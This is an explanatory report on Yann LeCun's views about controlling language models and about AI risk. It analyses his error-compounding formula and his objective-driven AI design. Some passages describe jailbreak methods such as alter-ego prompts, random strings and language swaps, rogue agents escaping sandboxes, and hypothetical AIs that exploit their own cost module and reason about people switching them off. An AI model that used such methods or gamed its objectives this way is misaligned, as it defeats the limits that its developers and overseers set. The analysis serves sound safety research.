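# Yann LeCun's two claims: language models cannot be controlled, and AI risk is a manageable engineering problem

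## The two claims, and how both could be true

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. He was born near Paris in 1960, finished his doctorate there in 1987 and then worked under Hinton in Toronto, according to Agenda Digitale's *AMI Labs*. He pioneered the convolutional neural network, a design that transformed image recognition. He spent twelve years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, where he became chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving, and he then founded AMI Labs, which has raised 1.03 billion dollars to build a different kind of AI.

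LeCun has long argued that further training cannot make language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, reliably factual or safe. He has argued for just as long that AI risk is an ordinary engineering problem. Believing that the most widely used AI cannot be controlled would seem to be grounds for alarm, but LeCun is among the least alarmed people in his field.

### How a language model writes

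A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. LeCun gave this account in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. "Autoregressive" means that each new token is fed back into the model, and he thinks people should keep the word in the models' name.

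In symbols, the probability that the model writes the answer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to a given prompt is a product with one factor for each token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. Developers take existing text, hide the next token, have the model predict it, and adjust the model's internal numbers (parameters) so that the right token becomes a little more likely. LeCun put the training text at around 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

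LeCun objects that a language model following this process doesn't plan its answer before producing the words. When a bilingual person explains a mathematical idea, he says, the thinking is much the same in French or English, because the person plans the answer before putting it into words. He compares a language model to a distracted person who answers an easy question automatically.

### What fine-tuning changes

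After this training, a model continues text in a likely way, which is not always what a user wants. Given a question, it might answer it or list more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or with rewards to change how it behaves.

LeCun describes two common ways of doing this in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Experts can write good answers for developers to use as training text. Or the model can produce many answers for people to rate, and developers then adjust its parameters to make answers like the well-rated ones more probable and answers like the badly rated ones less so. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it, so people don't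 have to rate it.

Either way, fine-tuning moves probabilities and leaves the writing process as it was. Suppose a fine-tuned model declines to explain how to make a poison. It declines because a refusal has become the likely continuation of prompts of that sort. Inside the model there is no separate rule that inspects the answer before it goes out. (A company can put a filter outside the model, but that is a different kind of safety measure, and it matters later in the argument.)

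LeCun's objection follows from this. Users can ask an unlimited number of things, and developers fine-tune for the common ones. But, as he told Manyika, "there's always a long tail of other questions and prompts" that the training examples missed, and a model that looked brilliant can fail at something basic when it gets one of them. He was talking mostly about mistakes, but training can also miss prompts that lead a model to break its rules of conduct. Users found such prompts early. Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs* describes how members of a Reddit forum got ChatGPT to break its own rules by having it take on an alter ego.

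### What he says about language models

LeCun set out his position in a LinkedIn post on 13 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT launched. He wrote that language models are useful as writing aids but don't plan or reason. He added that they make things up, a flaw that "can be mitigated but not fixed by human feedback". He predicted that better systems would be "factual, non toxic, and controllable", and that they would not be autoregressive language models.

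LeCun's sentence about human feedback is narrower than people sometimes make it. It concerns invented facts, and in it he grants that fine-tuning helps. A year later he was broader and blunter. His slides for a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), include the line "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and, directly below it, "They are not controllable". He supported this with a short formula in which the chance of a correct answer shrinks with every added token, and concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Elsewhere in the lecture he called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". According to the transcription in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he repeated the phrase in Paris in February 2025 and added that fine-tuning is the current approach for language models.

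In January 2026 he extended the point to agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision. The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated* quotes him asking how a system can plan a series of actions when it cannot predict their results. This is a worse problem than invented facts, because a reader can check a sentence before relying on it, but a wrong action has already happened by the time anyone can check it.

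Much depends on what "controllable" means, and the slides do not define it. The reading that best fits LeCun's argument about the long tail is that a model is controllable if its makers can reliably keep it within limits they set, including on inputs they did not foresee. On that reading, a model that behaves well in 999 conversations out of 1,000 does not refute his claim. He denies that more fine-tuning will ever make a model that usually stays within those limits do so reliably.

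He has not always been this firm. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That is consistent with "mitigated but not fixed" if he meant most dangerous answers most of the time, but if he meant it without qualification, he has abandoned a good part of what he said at Harvard.

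### What he says about AI risk

The other claim is about AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", and gave as the reason that no good design for a superintelligent system exists. His model for how the work will go is aviation. Nobody builds the first transatlantic jet and puts a thousand people in it untested, and airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. (TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers.)

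The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes at length LeCun's clearest statement that safety comes by iteration. He wrote that making AI safe is "going to be a process of iterative refinement", as it was with cars and aeroplanes. On Twitter he has listed the steps: build a prototype, try it at a small scale, release it to a few users, fix what goes wrong, and only then deploy it widely, at which point governments introduce standards.

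Critics and commentators often report LeCun as saying that AI safety is easy, but "easy" is their word. That forum post puts him among "people who think aligning AGI will be easy", then a few lines later quotes him as saying "I'm not saying it's going to be easy". LeCun adds that making jetliners reliable was not easy either. He came closest to "easy" in a remark to TIME about one part of the job, choosing the rules that a future system must obey. He called this "not as difficult an issue as people have made it to be" because it resembles writing laws for people.

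In one respect, LeCun's claim is stronger than saying that AI safety is easy. He wrote that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". A very hard problem can still be safe to attempt if every failure leaves someone to learn from it. The aviation comparison depends on that condition, since a crash kills the passengers but investigators can then publish a report. People who fear AI more than LeCun does can accept everything he says about iteration and still dispute the condition. He has not softened his claim. In October 2026 he professed to have no concerns about human extinction, as reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

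LeCun says that arguments about the dangers of superhuman AI are premature until a credible design exists. By the same reasoning, confidence in its safety seems premature too. He would presumably point to the record of other technologies, which is some evidence, though not direct evidence about superhuman AI.

### Both claims in one remark

LeCun presented the two positions together at a Meta event for journalists in Paris on 13 June 2023. He said that people imagine catastrophes because they have in mind today's autoregressive models, which sometimes talk nonsense, and they say that this technology is not safe. "They are right," he said. "It's not. But it's also not the future." *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023), which reports these remarks, also quotes LeCun as saying that language models are not controllable and that there may be no way to give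 them guardrails that users cannot easily get around. In the same talk, he predicted that developers would almost completely abandon these models within a few years.

The two claims are logically consistent. The claim about control is about language models, which are one kind of AI, while the claim about risk is about what people will manage to do with AI over the long run. An engineer in 1930 could have believed that no amount of better stitching would make a hydrogen airship safe, and also that flying would one day be safer than driving. Those beliefs would have conflicted only if hydrogen airships had kept carrying passengers.

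So the two claims conflict only if, at the same time, language models can do serious harm, people still use them, and nothing outside them limits the harm. LeCun has ruled out the usual engineering remedy, which is to fix the faulty part, and in that situation no other remedy is in place. His claims are consistent as long as at least one of the three conditions is false at any given time, though it can be a different one at different times. For example, language models could be too weak to do serious harm for some years, then fall out of use before they become capable of it.

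"Serious harm" needs a definite meaning here because LeCun already grants that AI will hurt some people. If it means human extinction, the conflict may never arise, and his position becomes very hard to test. A more useful threshold is harm to outsiders that nobody could accept as a normal part of learning, such as an attack on a hospital's computers or real help to someone making a biological weapon.

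### Three ways out

The weakness reply, as this report calls it, is that uncontrollable language models pose little danger because they are not capable enough. According to the forum post, LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that these models are uncontrollable, but thinks they lack the power to be a threat. He told TIME in 2023 that current systems pose no existential risk, and Fortune (2026) still summarised his view in similar terms in January 2026. That September, at Sciences Po in Paris, he called language models "très limités dans leurs capacités" (very limited in their abilities) and no viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

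The reply is about present models, so it needs checking again with each new generation. It would fail if language models did serious damage, or if realistic tests showed that they could, even if they still lacked common sense. LeCun often points out that no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can. That is a fair measure of how far AI is from human intelligence, but breaking into a computer network doesn't require physical skill. He has himself explained that these models do comparatively well at code because the world inside a program is limited, deterministic and fully observable, unlike the physical world, so computer security is the first place to look for trouble.

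The replacement reply is that AI capable enough to be dangerous will be built on a different, controllable design. This is what "not the future" means in the Paris remark. LeCun's proposed design is objective-driven AI, which would predict the outcomes of its possible actions and choose those that best meet stated objectives, some of them fixed for safety. The reply would fail if language models became dangerous before they were replaced, or if the new design proved no easier to control.

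The argument also depends on what counts as a replacement. In some systems, a language model now generates many candidate answers and a second network chooses among them. LeCun said in the conversation with Manyika that these are "no longer pure LLMs". But they still generate text one token at a time, and their makers still rely on fine-tuning to control their behavior. If such systems turn out to be dangerous, saying that they are only partly language models will not help his case.

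On the containment reply, a model may be both unreliable and capable but still be safe if the systems around it limit what it can do. The main tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. In Paris in 2023, LeCun said that people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Testing a model in a sandbox before release is a weaker measure than keeping it in one afterwards. LeCun moved towards the stronger measure when he blamed leaky sandboxes for the rogue agents of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

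A single escape through a badly configured sandbox would not defeat this reply, because it would show that somebody did the job poorly, and engineers learn from that. Repeated escapes from the best sandboxes that well-funded laboratories can build would be much more damaging, and so would evidence that companies cannot afford to isolate their agents. An agent that books travel or repairs a customer's software needs access to the outside world to do its job, so every restriction on that access makes it less useful to its owner.

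Containment also depends on the model's weakness, because a sandbox holds only as long as the program inside is not good enough at finding its holes. Finding them is a computer security skill, and computer security is where language models are likely to improve soonest.

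## 2023: the argument that errors multiply with length

LeCun's best-known reason for saying that language models cannot be fixed is a one-line probability argument. He presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, then posted it in a Twitter thread. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the thread. The same line appears on his Harvard slide from a year later.

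### The derivation

All possible answers to a question can be drawn as a tree. The prompt is the root, each choice of next token is a branch, and each complete answer is a path from the root to a tip. The correct answers form a much smaller tree inside the big one. The per-token error rate, e, is the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the smaller tree.

A one-token answer is correct with probability 1 − e. A two-token answer is correct only if the first token stays inside the tree and the second does too, which has probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). Each further token multiplies the result by 1 − e again, so for an answer of n tokens:

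P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Since 1 − e is less than 1, the chance of a correct answer, (1 − e)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small e is. For small e, it halves about every 0.69/e tokens.

| Per-token error rate e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Chance halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
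| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

A model with one-tenth the error rate per token can write an answer about ten times as long with the same chance of success. To have a 99% chance of getting all the tokens right in a 10,000-token answer, a model would need an error rate of about one in a million per token.

LeCun granted in the thread that training can make e smaller, but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He added that human-feedback training (RLHF) may also reduce e, but the decay would still be exponential. He proposed fixing this by making language models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency, which is the "major redesign" on his Harvard slide.

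The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the problem is "not fixable." The formula implies that no fixed e above zero is low enough for answers of unlimited length, which nobody needs. For any particular length, a low enough e makes a correct answer as likely as anyone could want. LeCun therefore also needs a reason why e cannot fall that far, and the formula doesn't provide one.

### What the formula assumes

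LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that treating the errors as independent is "a very strong assumption". *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a later restatement, lists three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected later. The picture of the tree adds a fourth assumption, that a single token can permanently remove an answer from the set of correct answers.

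Take constant e. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model is very unlikely to get "of" wrong, and nearly all the risk is in "Canberra". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates, one for the k tokens that matter and one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens have no chance of error. The answer is correct 82% of the time. An answer ten times as long with only 40 key tokens is correct 67% of the time. With a constant error rate e for every token, set so that 1,000-token answers are correct 82% of the time, the longer answer would be correct 13% of the time. If the number of key tokens, k, stops growing, extra length barely lowers accuracy.

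But e could also rise as the output gets longer. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) proposes that the chance of a correct reasoning step falls exponentially as the reasoning gets longer, which would make long answers even less reliable than LeCun's formula implies. This is a hypothesis, and its exact form was chosen partly for mathematical convenience.

Errors are not independent if they cluster in certain answers. A model might make no errors on half of its subjects and get 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate would be 1%, so the formula implies that only 0.004% of its 1,000-token answers would be correct. But about half would be correct, because the model makes no errors on half of its subjects. The average error rate can therefore be a very poor guide to how often long answers are correct.

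Errors can also be dependent because one mistake makes the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a rough model in which the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with no earlier mistakes and c measures how much earlier mistakes raise it. The paper does not fit q or c to data, but if c were 0.01, the failure rate at the hundredth step would be about 2.7 times the rate at the first. This dependence matters less in LeCun's formula, because once one wrong token has made an answer incorrect, later errors cannot change the result. It matters much more when recovery is possible, because a model that has made a mistake must then write well enough to correct it.

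A model can recover from an error partway through an answer. For example, it might write that 17 × 24 is 398, check by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, get 408, and correct itself. The final answer is right, although under LeCun's formula it could no longer be right once the model had written "398".

To allow for this, let r be the chance at each token that an answer which has gone wrong gets back on track. In the long run, the answer is on track r/(r + e) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. If r is zero, this becomes LeCun's formula, in which the chance of a correct answer falls toward zero as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits systems with a checker attached, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but his post reports no results. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in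 Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment of the decay, still has to assume that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

The most troublesome assumption in LeCun's argument is the tree of correct answers. Strictly, a token leaves the tree only if no correct answer begins with the text so far. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and begins with "Sydney". It could still give a correct answer by continuing, "Sydney is what many people guess, but the capital is Canberra", so "Sydney" is inside the tree. By this definition, leaving the tree is permanent, but it must be rare, since a model that can write "no, that's wrong" can rescue nearly any opening. If e instead counts ordinary mistakes, they may be common, but they are not permanent. The formula is alarming only if e is the rate of ordinary mistakes and every one of them is final.

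Some output comes close to meeting both conditions. If a user needs working code, a wrong token will break it no matter what the model writes afterward, unless the model can go back and edit. Similarly, an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

### Error accumulation before LeCun's formula

Researchers had worried about this for years under the name "exposure bias". A model trains on text that people wrote, but when it answers, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Someone who learned to drive only from recordings of a driver who never leaves the lane would have a similar problem, because they would not have seen how to get back into it.

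Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a result about such learners from imitation learning, the study of machines that copy an expert. If a learner's average error is ε per step on the expert's own path, its total excess error over T steps lies between T × ε and T² × ε. The total is T × ε if mistakes do not cause further mistakes, and T² × ε in the worst case. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the total is between 0.1 and 10.

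They tested this on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it 20,000 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles and had it continue each to at most 512 tokens. Its accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, near the worst end of the range. When the program always picked the most probable next token, the model made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation, and one continuation kept repeating a single sentence about a naval blockade. When the program picked tokens with some randomness, the excess fell to 25%.

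So researchers had measured errors building up in a real language model before LeCun posted his formula. But the model was tiny by later standards, and the "expert" was another GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so the study measured drift from that model's predictions, not falsehood. The gap between 61% and 25% also weakens the case that decay is unavoidable, because both runs used the same model and differed only in the method of choosing tokens. Arora and colleagues acknowledge a 2019 study by He and colleagues that found language models could recover from their own errors.

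### The objections of 2023 and 2024

LeCun's slides also carried the line that autoregressive language models "are doomed", and critics soon replied online. Their main objection was that models already revised their own work. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it can notice a wrong intermediate result and correct it, so its chance of being right can go up as the text gets longer. They also objected that, because scientists make mistakes at some rate per page, the formula would wrongly predict that a long enough research programme yields nothing true. Experiments catch many of those mistakes, and a language model can likewise get corrections from outside, from a user's reply or an error message after running its code.

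These replies refute the formula as a general law, but they don't show that a model will notice any particular mistake. LeCun's defenders reasonably answered that chess books contain hardly any illegal moves, so a model that has lost track of a rook in its own analysis has seen very little text in which a writer notices such a slip and corrects it. It is likely to continue its analysis with the rook in the wrong place. One would expect models to recover well from errors that people correct in public, such as slips of grammar, and badly in fields where people publish only the finished work. Reinforcement learning eases the problem because the model trains on its own output and can earn rewards for recovering. In 2025 and 2026, researchers set out to measure how much it helps on long tasks.

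To notice an error, a model also needs some internal sign that something is wrong, and one experiment found such a sign. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined how Mistral-7B, a small open model, predicted the last digit of an answer. In 37 × 48, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8, so mistakes in the other digits shouldn't matter. But the model was more often right, and more confident, when the preceding digits were correct. Early errors therefore made later ones more likely. The paper also infers that the model can distinguish a correct beginning from an incorrect one even when it cannot write the correct one itself. A system could use that signal to go back and try again.

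Bachmann and Nagarajan make a deeper criticism in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They accept that errors can compound while a model writes. But they argue that a model with a small error rate at each step must already have learned something close to a good plan and is only failing to carry it out. A program wrapped around the model could check each step and back up after a mistake. They worry more that a model might never learn to plan, in which case checking its steps afterwards won't help.

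They built a simple puzzle to show this. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the route from the centre to a goal at the end of one of them. Only the first step is hard, because after that there is just one way to go. But during training, the model sees the correct route so far each time it predicts the next point. It soon learns to look up which point follows the last one, which is enough for every step but the first. After that, almost nothing in the training teaches it to look ahead.

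The models fitted up to 200,000 training puzzles perfectly but did no better than guessing on new puzzles of the same kind. They found the route about 49% of the time with two paths, about 20% with five, and 8 to 10% with ten. Snowballing was not the cause, because a small model completed routes of up to 40 points with almost no loss of accuracy when Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the first step. When they trained models to write the route backwards, from the goal to the centre, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in almost every case.

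The result supports LeCun's complaint that language models don't plan, at least on this puzzle. But the models that wrote the route backwards also wrote one token at a time, so token-by-token writing cannot be why the others failed. They failed because of what their training rewarded. The largest model in the experiments was a version of GPT-2, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the same failure affects ordinary text.

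### From "not factual" to "not controllable"

LeCun's slide puts "They are not controllable" directly above the definition of e, but the formula doesn't support that claim. It concerns whether an answer is correct, which is different from whether the model stays within the limits its makers set. A model can get the year of a battle wrong without breaking any of those limits, and it can break one by giving a stranger instructions for making a nerve agent, even if every token is correct.

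One could try to repair the argument by redrawing the tree to contain all the acceptable answers, not just the correct ones. Then e becomes the chance that a token breaks a limit. In one way the formula fits this version better, since a model cannot take back dangerous instructions later in the answer. But a constant e now makes very little sense, because the risk depends far more on what the user asked than on how long the answer is. A model writing a cookbook is in almost no danger of breaking a safety rule, and a cookbook of 100,000 tokens is hardly more dangerous than a recipe of 300. With a request for a nerve agent, most of the risk comes in the first few tokens, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply.

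Fridman asked LeCun whether training might bias the model toward the truth, since true statements should be common in its training text. LeCun answered with his point about the long tail of prompts, which doesn't depend on length. He said fine-tuning might cover "80% or whatever" of what people ask, but only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and anyone can break the model by finding a prompt unlike those it trained on. In one of his examples, people added an essentially random string of characters to a prompt and got the model to ignore its training. In the other, people took a question that the model answered well in English, replaced a few words with the same words in another language, and got nonsense.

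This is a much better argument for "not controllable" than the formula. If only one prompt in a million gets a model to break its rules, someone typing at random would almost never find one. But people who want to break the rules search for such prompts deliberately, and they can share any that work. Developers can test only the prompts they think of, so they may miss some that these people find.

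The number of possible prompts still doesn't prove the argument, because there are also infinitely many sums, and a child who has practised a few hundred can do most of the others. LeCun grants that a model will cope with prompts similar to those in its training, so the dispute is over how different a prompt must be before the model fails when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. This can't be calculated from a formula, and the evidence comes from later experiments on safety training.

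The argument about prompts doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. A system that produced its whole answer at once, but had learned its limits from examples, would meet the same unfamiliar prompts and could fail on them in the same way. This is awkward for LeCun, because it means giving up autoregression would not be enough to make AI controllable. The new design would also have to get its limits from something other than training on examples, or learn them in a way that works on inputs nobody foresaw.

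## 2022 to 2026: the design meant to replace language models

LeCun proposes building a machine's limits into the calculation that selects its actions, instead of teaching it those limits from examples. He published the idea in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched. LeCun (2022) called it a position paper and said that other people had already formulated almost everything in it. He added a way of fitting the pieces together, which he now calls objective-driven AI.

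### How the machine chooses an action

The design divides the work among separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. A world model predicts the state that will follow from an action. A cost module scores each predicted state, with higher numbers for worse states, and an actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

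On his Harvard slides, LeCun divides the cost into two kinds. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are fixed terms whose purpose is to rule out unsafe actions, and they apply to every state along the way as well as to the last one. Let s₀ be the current state, aₜ the action at step t, G the guardrail cost and w its weight. The machine looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

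F = Σ [ C_task(sₜ) + w × G(sₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T, where sₜ = Pred(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Pred is the world model, so each cost in the sum is for a state the machine has predicted but not yet observed. If a program can compute how a small change in an action would change the total, the actor can improve its plan by adjusting its actions in the direction that lowers it. Otherwise the actor has to search among separate alternatives, as a chess program does.

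The machine then carries out only the first action or two, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model-predictive control, which LeCun says has been standard in control engineering since the 1950s. In his version, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost function.

### A robot, a child and a cup of tea

Suppose a household robot must carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to a table, and a child is sitting on the floor in between. The robot plans 30 seconds ahead in one-second steps. The task cost is 1 for every second the tea is not yet on the table. The guardrail cost is zero when the nearest person is at least a metre away and rises linearly to 1 as the distance falls to zero, so a second spent 0.2 metres from the child adds 0.8. The robot has four possible plans.

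| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 5 | Total, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the child | 5 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 37 |
| Around the sofa | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 10 | 16 |
| Through the hallway | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With a weight of 1, the robot brushes past the child. With 5 it goes around the sofa, and with 20 it takes the hallway. The plan changes at weights of 2.5 and 15. Changing this one number changes the robot's behaviour without any retraining.

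A very high weight can also keep the robot from doing its task. Suppose the weight is 100 and a visitor is standing in the hallway, which adds 0.4 to the guardrail cost of the hallway route. The three routes now cost 165, 48 and 54, while staying in the kitchen costs 30, so the robot stays there and the tea goes cold. An owner who wants tea will be tempted to lower the weight.

With the weight back at 20 and the visitor gone, suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the child is about to crawl out of the room. The predicted guardrail cost of the direct route falls to zero and the route's total predicted cost to 5, so the robot takes it, but the real cost is 37. The guardrail cost was calculated correctly for a predicted state that never occurred. A higher weight doesn't help, because even a weight of 1,000 multiplied by zero is zero.

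Frequent replanning helps a little, because after a second the robot can see that the child hasn't moved. It doesn't help if the world model keeps predicting that the child will move at any moment, or if the first action causes the harm.

In his slides, LeCun also suggests having the world model produce several possible futures and planning for either the average or the worst of them. If the model gives the child a 10% chance of staying put, the direct route has an average cost of 8.2, against 8.8 around the sofa and 14 through the hallway, so the robot still takes the direct route. If it plans for the worst case, it takes the hallway. But a worst-case plan protects only against the futures that the model includes, and a model trained without examples of toddlers may leave out the important one.

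### Why he calls this safe by design

An objective-driven machine checks each plan against its guardrails before it acts, whereas a fine-tuned language model relies on its training examples. The robot doesn't need examples of keeping away from children in a particular room, because it computes the distance again wherever it is. This is what LeCun means by safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Near the end of the Harvard lecture, he made the stronger claim, of such machines, that guardrail objectives "can make them safe by construction".

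He made the same case in Seoul in October 2026. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* quotes him asking how anyone can ensure a system acts safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. He said this applies in the digital world too. This is a good argument that acting safely requires prediction, but the robot with the tea could predict consequences and still got one wrong.

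The formula also doesn't fully support the phrase "safe by construction." It adds costs, so a big enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for breaking a guardrail, as happened at weights of 1 and 5. Builders could make the guardrail absolute by forbidding any plan that breaks it, but the robot would then stop moving in every crowded kitchen.

In the 2022 paper, LeCun made the basic cost terms immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But he let the configurator set the weights on those terms and change them from one task to the next, and a guardrail that nobody can edit is useless if its weight is close to zero. Presumably a careful builder would fix the weights of the safety terms as well.

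The other weak point is that planning is slow. In the paper's design, the machine therefore trains a second network, called a policy, to imitate the plans that the slow search produced. The machine can then act directly on what it perceives, without running the world model or computing the costs. LeCun compares this to a person who no longer has to think about a practised skill. But the policy has learned its limits from examples, as a fine-tuned language model has, and it could fail in the same way in a situation the examples don't cover. Builders could require full planning whenever a person is nearby, but the machine would then lose the speed that the policy was meant to provide.

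### Writing down what people want

Distance to the nearest person is an easy guardrail because a sensor can roughly measure it. The 2022 paper more ambitiously suggests that a machine's cost could fall when it perceives joy in the people around it or receives their praise, and rise when they are in pain. It covers these ideas in a few phrases and doesn't explain how a program would compute them.

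Steven Byrnes works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motivations. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he guessed at how a builder might fill this gap. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" A network would learn to predict the scores, and the builder would then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

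Byrnes describes a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they thank it deliriously all day. Such a machine might get full marks for joy, praise and company, and zero for pain. He would expect something like this, though not necessarily this exact outcome. His example also shows that being immutable is different from being written by hand. The frozen network cannot change, but it learned what joy looks like from labelled examples, which would not have included people kept happy with heroin.

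LeCun's general answer to worries about badly chosen objectives is that people are very unlikely to be clever enough to build superintelligent systems and yet "not smart enough to design good objectives so that they behave properly". He said this in 2023 while discussing a proposed six-month pause in AI development with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*).

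This argument has some force, because the builders would be experts and would test their machine throughout its development. But building a good world model and writing a good objective are different skills, and failures in the second can take longer to notice. A robot whose world model predicts badly drops cups on the first day, while a badly written objective can look fine until the machine is capable enough to find an unusual case in which following it does harm.

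In the same conversation, LeCun said that social networks had fixed some side effects of their ranking algorithms in advance and others only after they occurred, perhaps with some bad effects in the meantime. He offered this as evidence that the industry corrects itself. The example supports that claim, but it also shows that very able engineers built a working system without foreseeing all the effects of its objective.

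In his Harvard slides, LeCun proposes to align AI with what people want by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes. In Seoul he admitted that the guardrails are not simple to build. The plan is reasonable, but it gives up part of the contrast with fine-tuning, because guardrails found by testing can be relied on only in the kinds of situation that somebody thought to test.

LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about when to do this work. LeCun asked Ng how anyone could design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Byrnes thinks the 2022 paper is already specific enough to work on. He compares building everything else first to breeding a new intelligent species and putting off the question of whether it will care about people. Byrnes seems right about this. He could find particular faults in the cost module because LeCun had described the module, and LeCun can hardly say it is too early to discuss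 the safety of a design that he presents as the safe one.

### Plans that exploit mistakes

A search for the plan with the lowest predicted cost also favors plans whose cost the machine underestimates. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model or the cost module will rate a given dangerous plan as excellent. If the search considers ten dangerous plans, the chance that at least one is rated excellent is about 1%. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The search will tend to choose such a plan because its predicted cost is low.

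This is the same arithmetic as LeCun's error formula, applied to plans instead of tokens, and it has some of the same faults. But it still gives a reason to expect that a more powerful search will find more of a cost module's mistakes if the module hasn't improved too.

Byrnes describes this as the machine becoming the adversary of its own cost module. He imagines an AI whose cost falls when it watches films of happy people. It starts editing its own films and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost further, because they fool the frozen network. He adds that these films are harmless until the AI works out that people might want to switch it off.

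He finds the same problem in the critic, the trainable part of the cost module. Looking far ahead with the world model takes a lot of computation, so the critic learns from past experience to estimate how much cost a state will lead to later. An AI that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in that experience. The critic's estimates will be least reliable for those plans, and the search will select the ones whose costs the critic underestimates most.

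One remedy is to add a penalty for plans that lead into unfamiliar territory. LeCun's slides list "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" among the problems still to solve, along with learning cost modules. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea but objects that the obvious versions would stop the AI from learning new things or doing research. This objection matters less for a robot that carries tea or for most factory machines, which can stay within familiar situations. But LeCun expects his design to lead eventually to systems like a superhuman scientist, which cannot.

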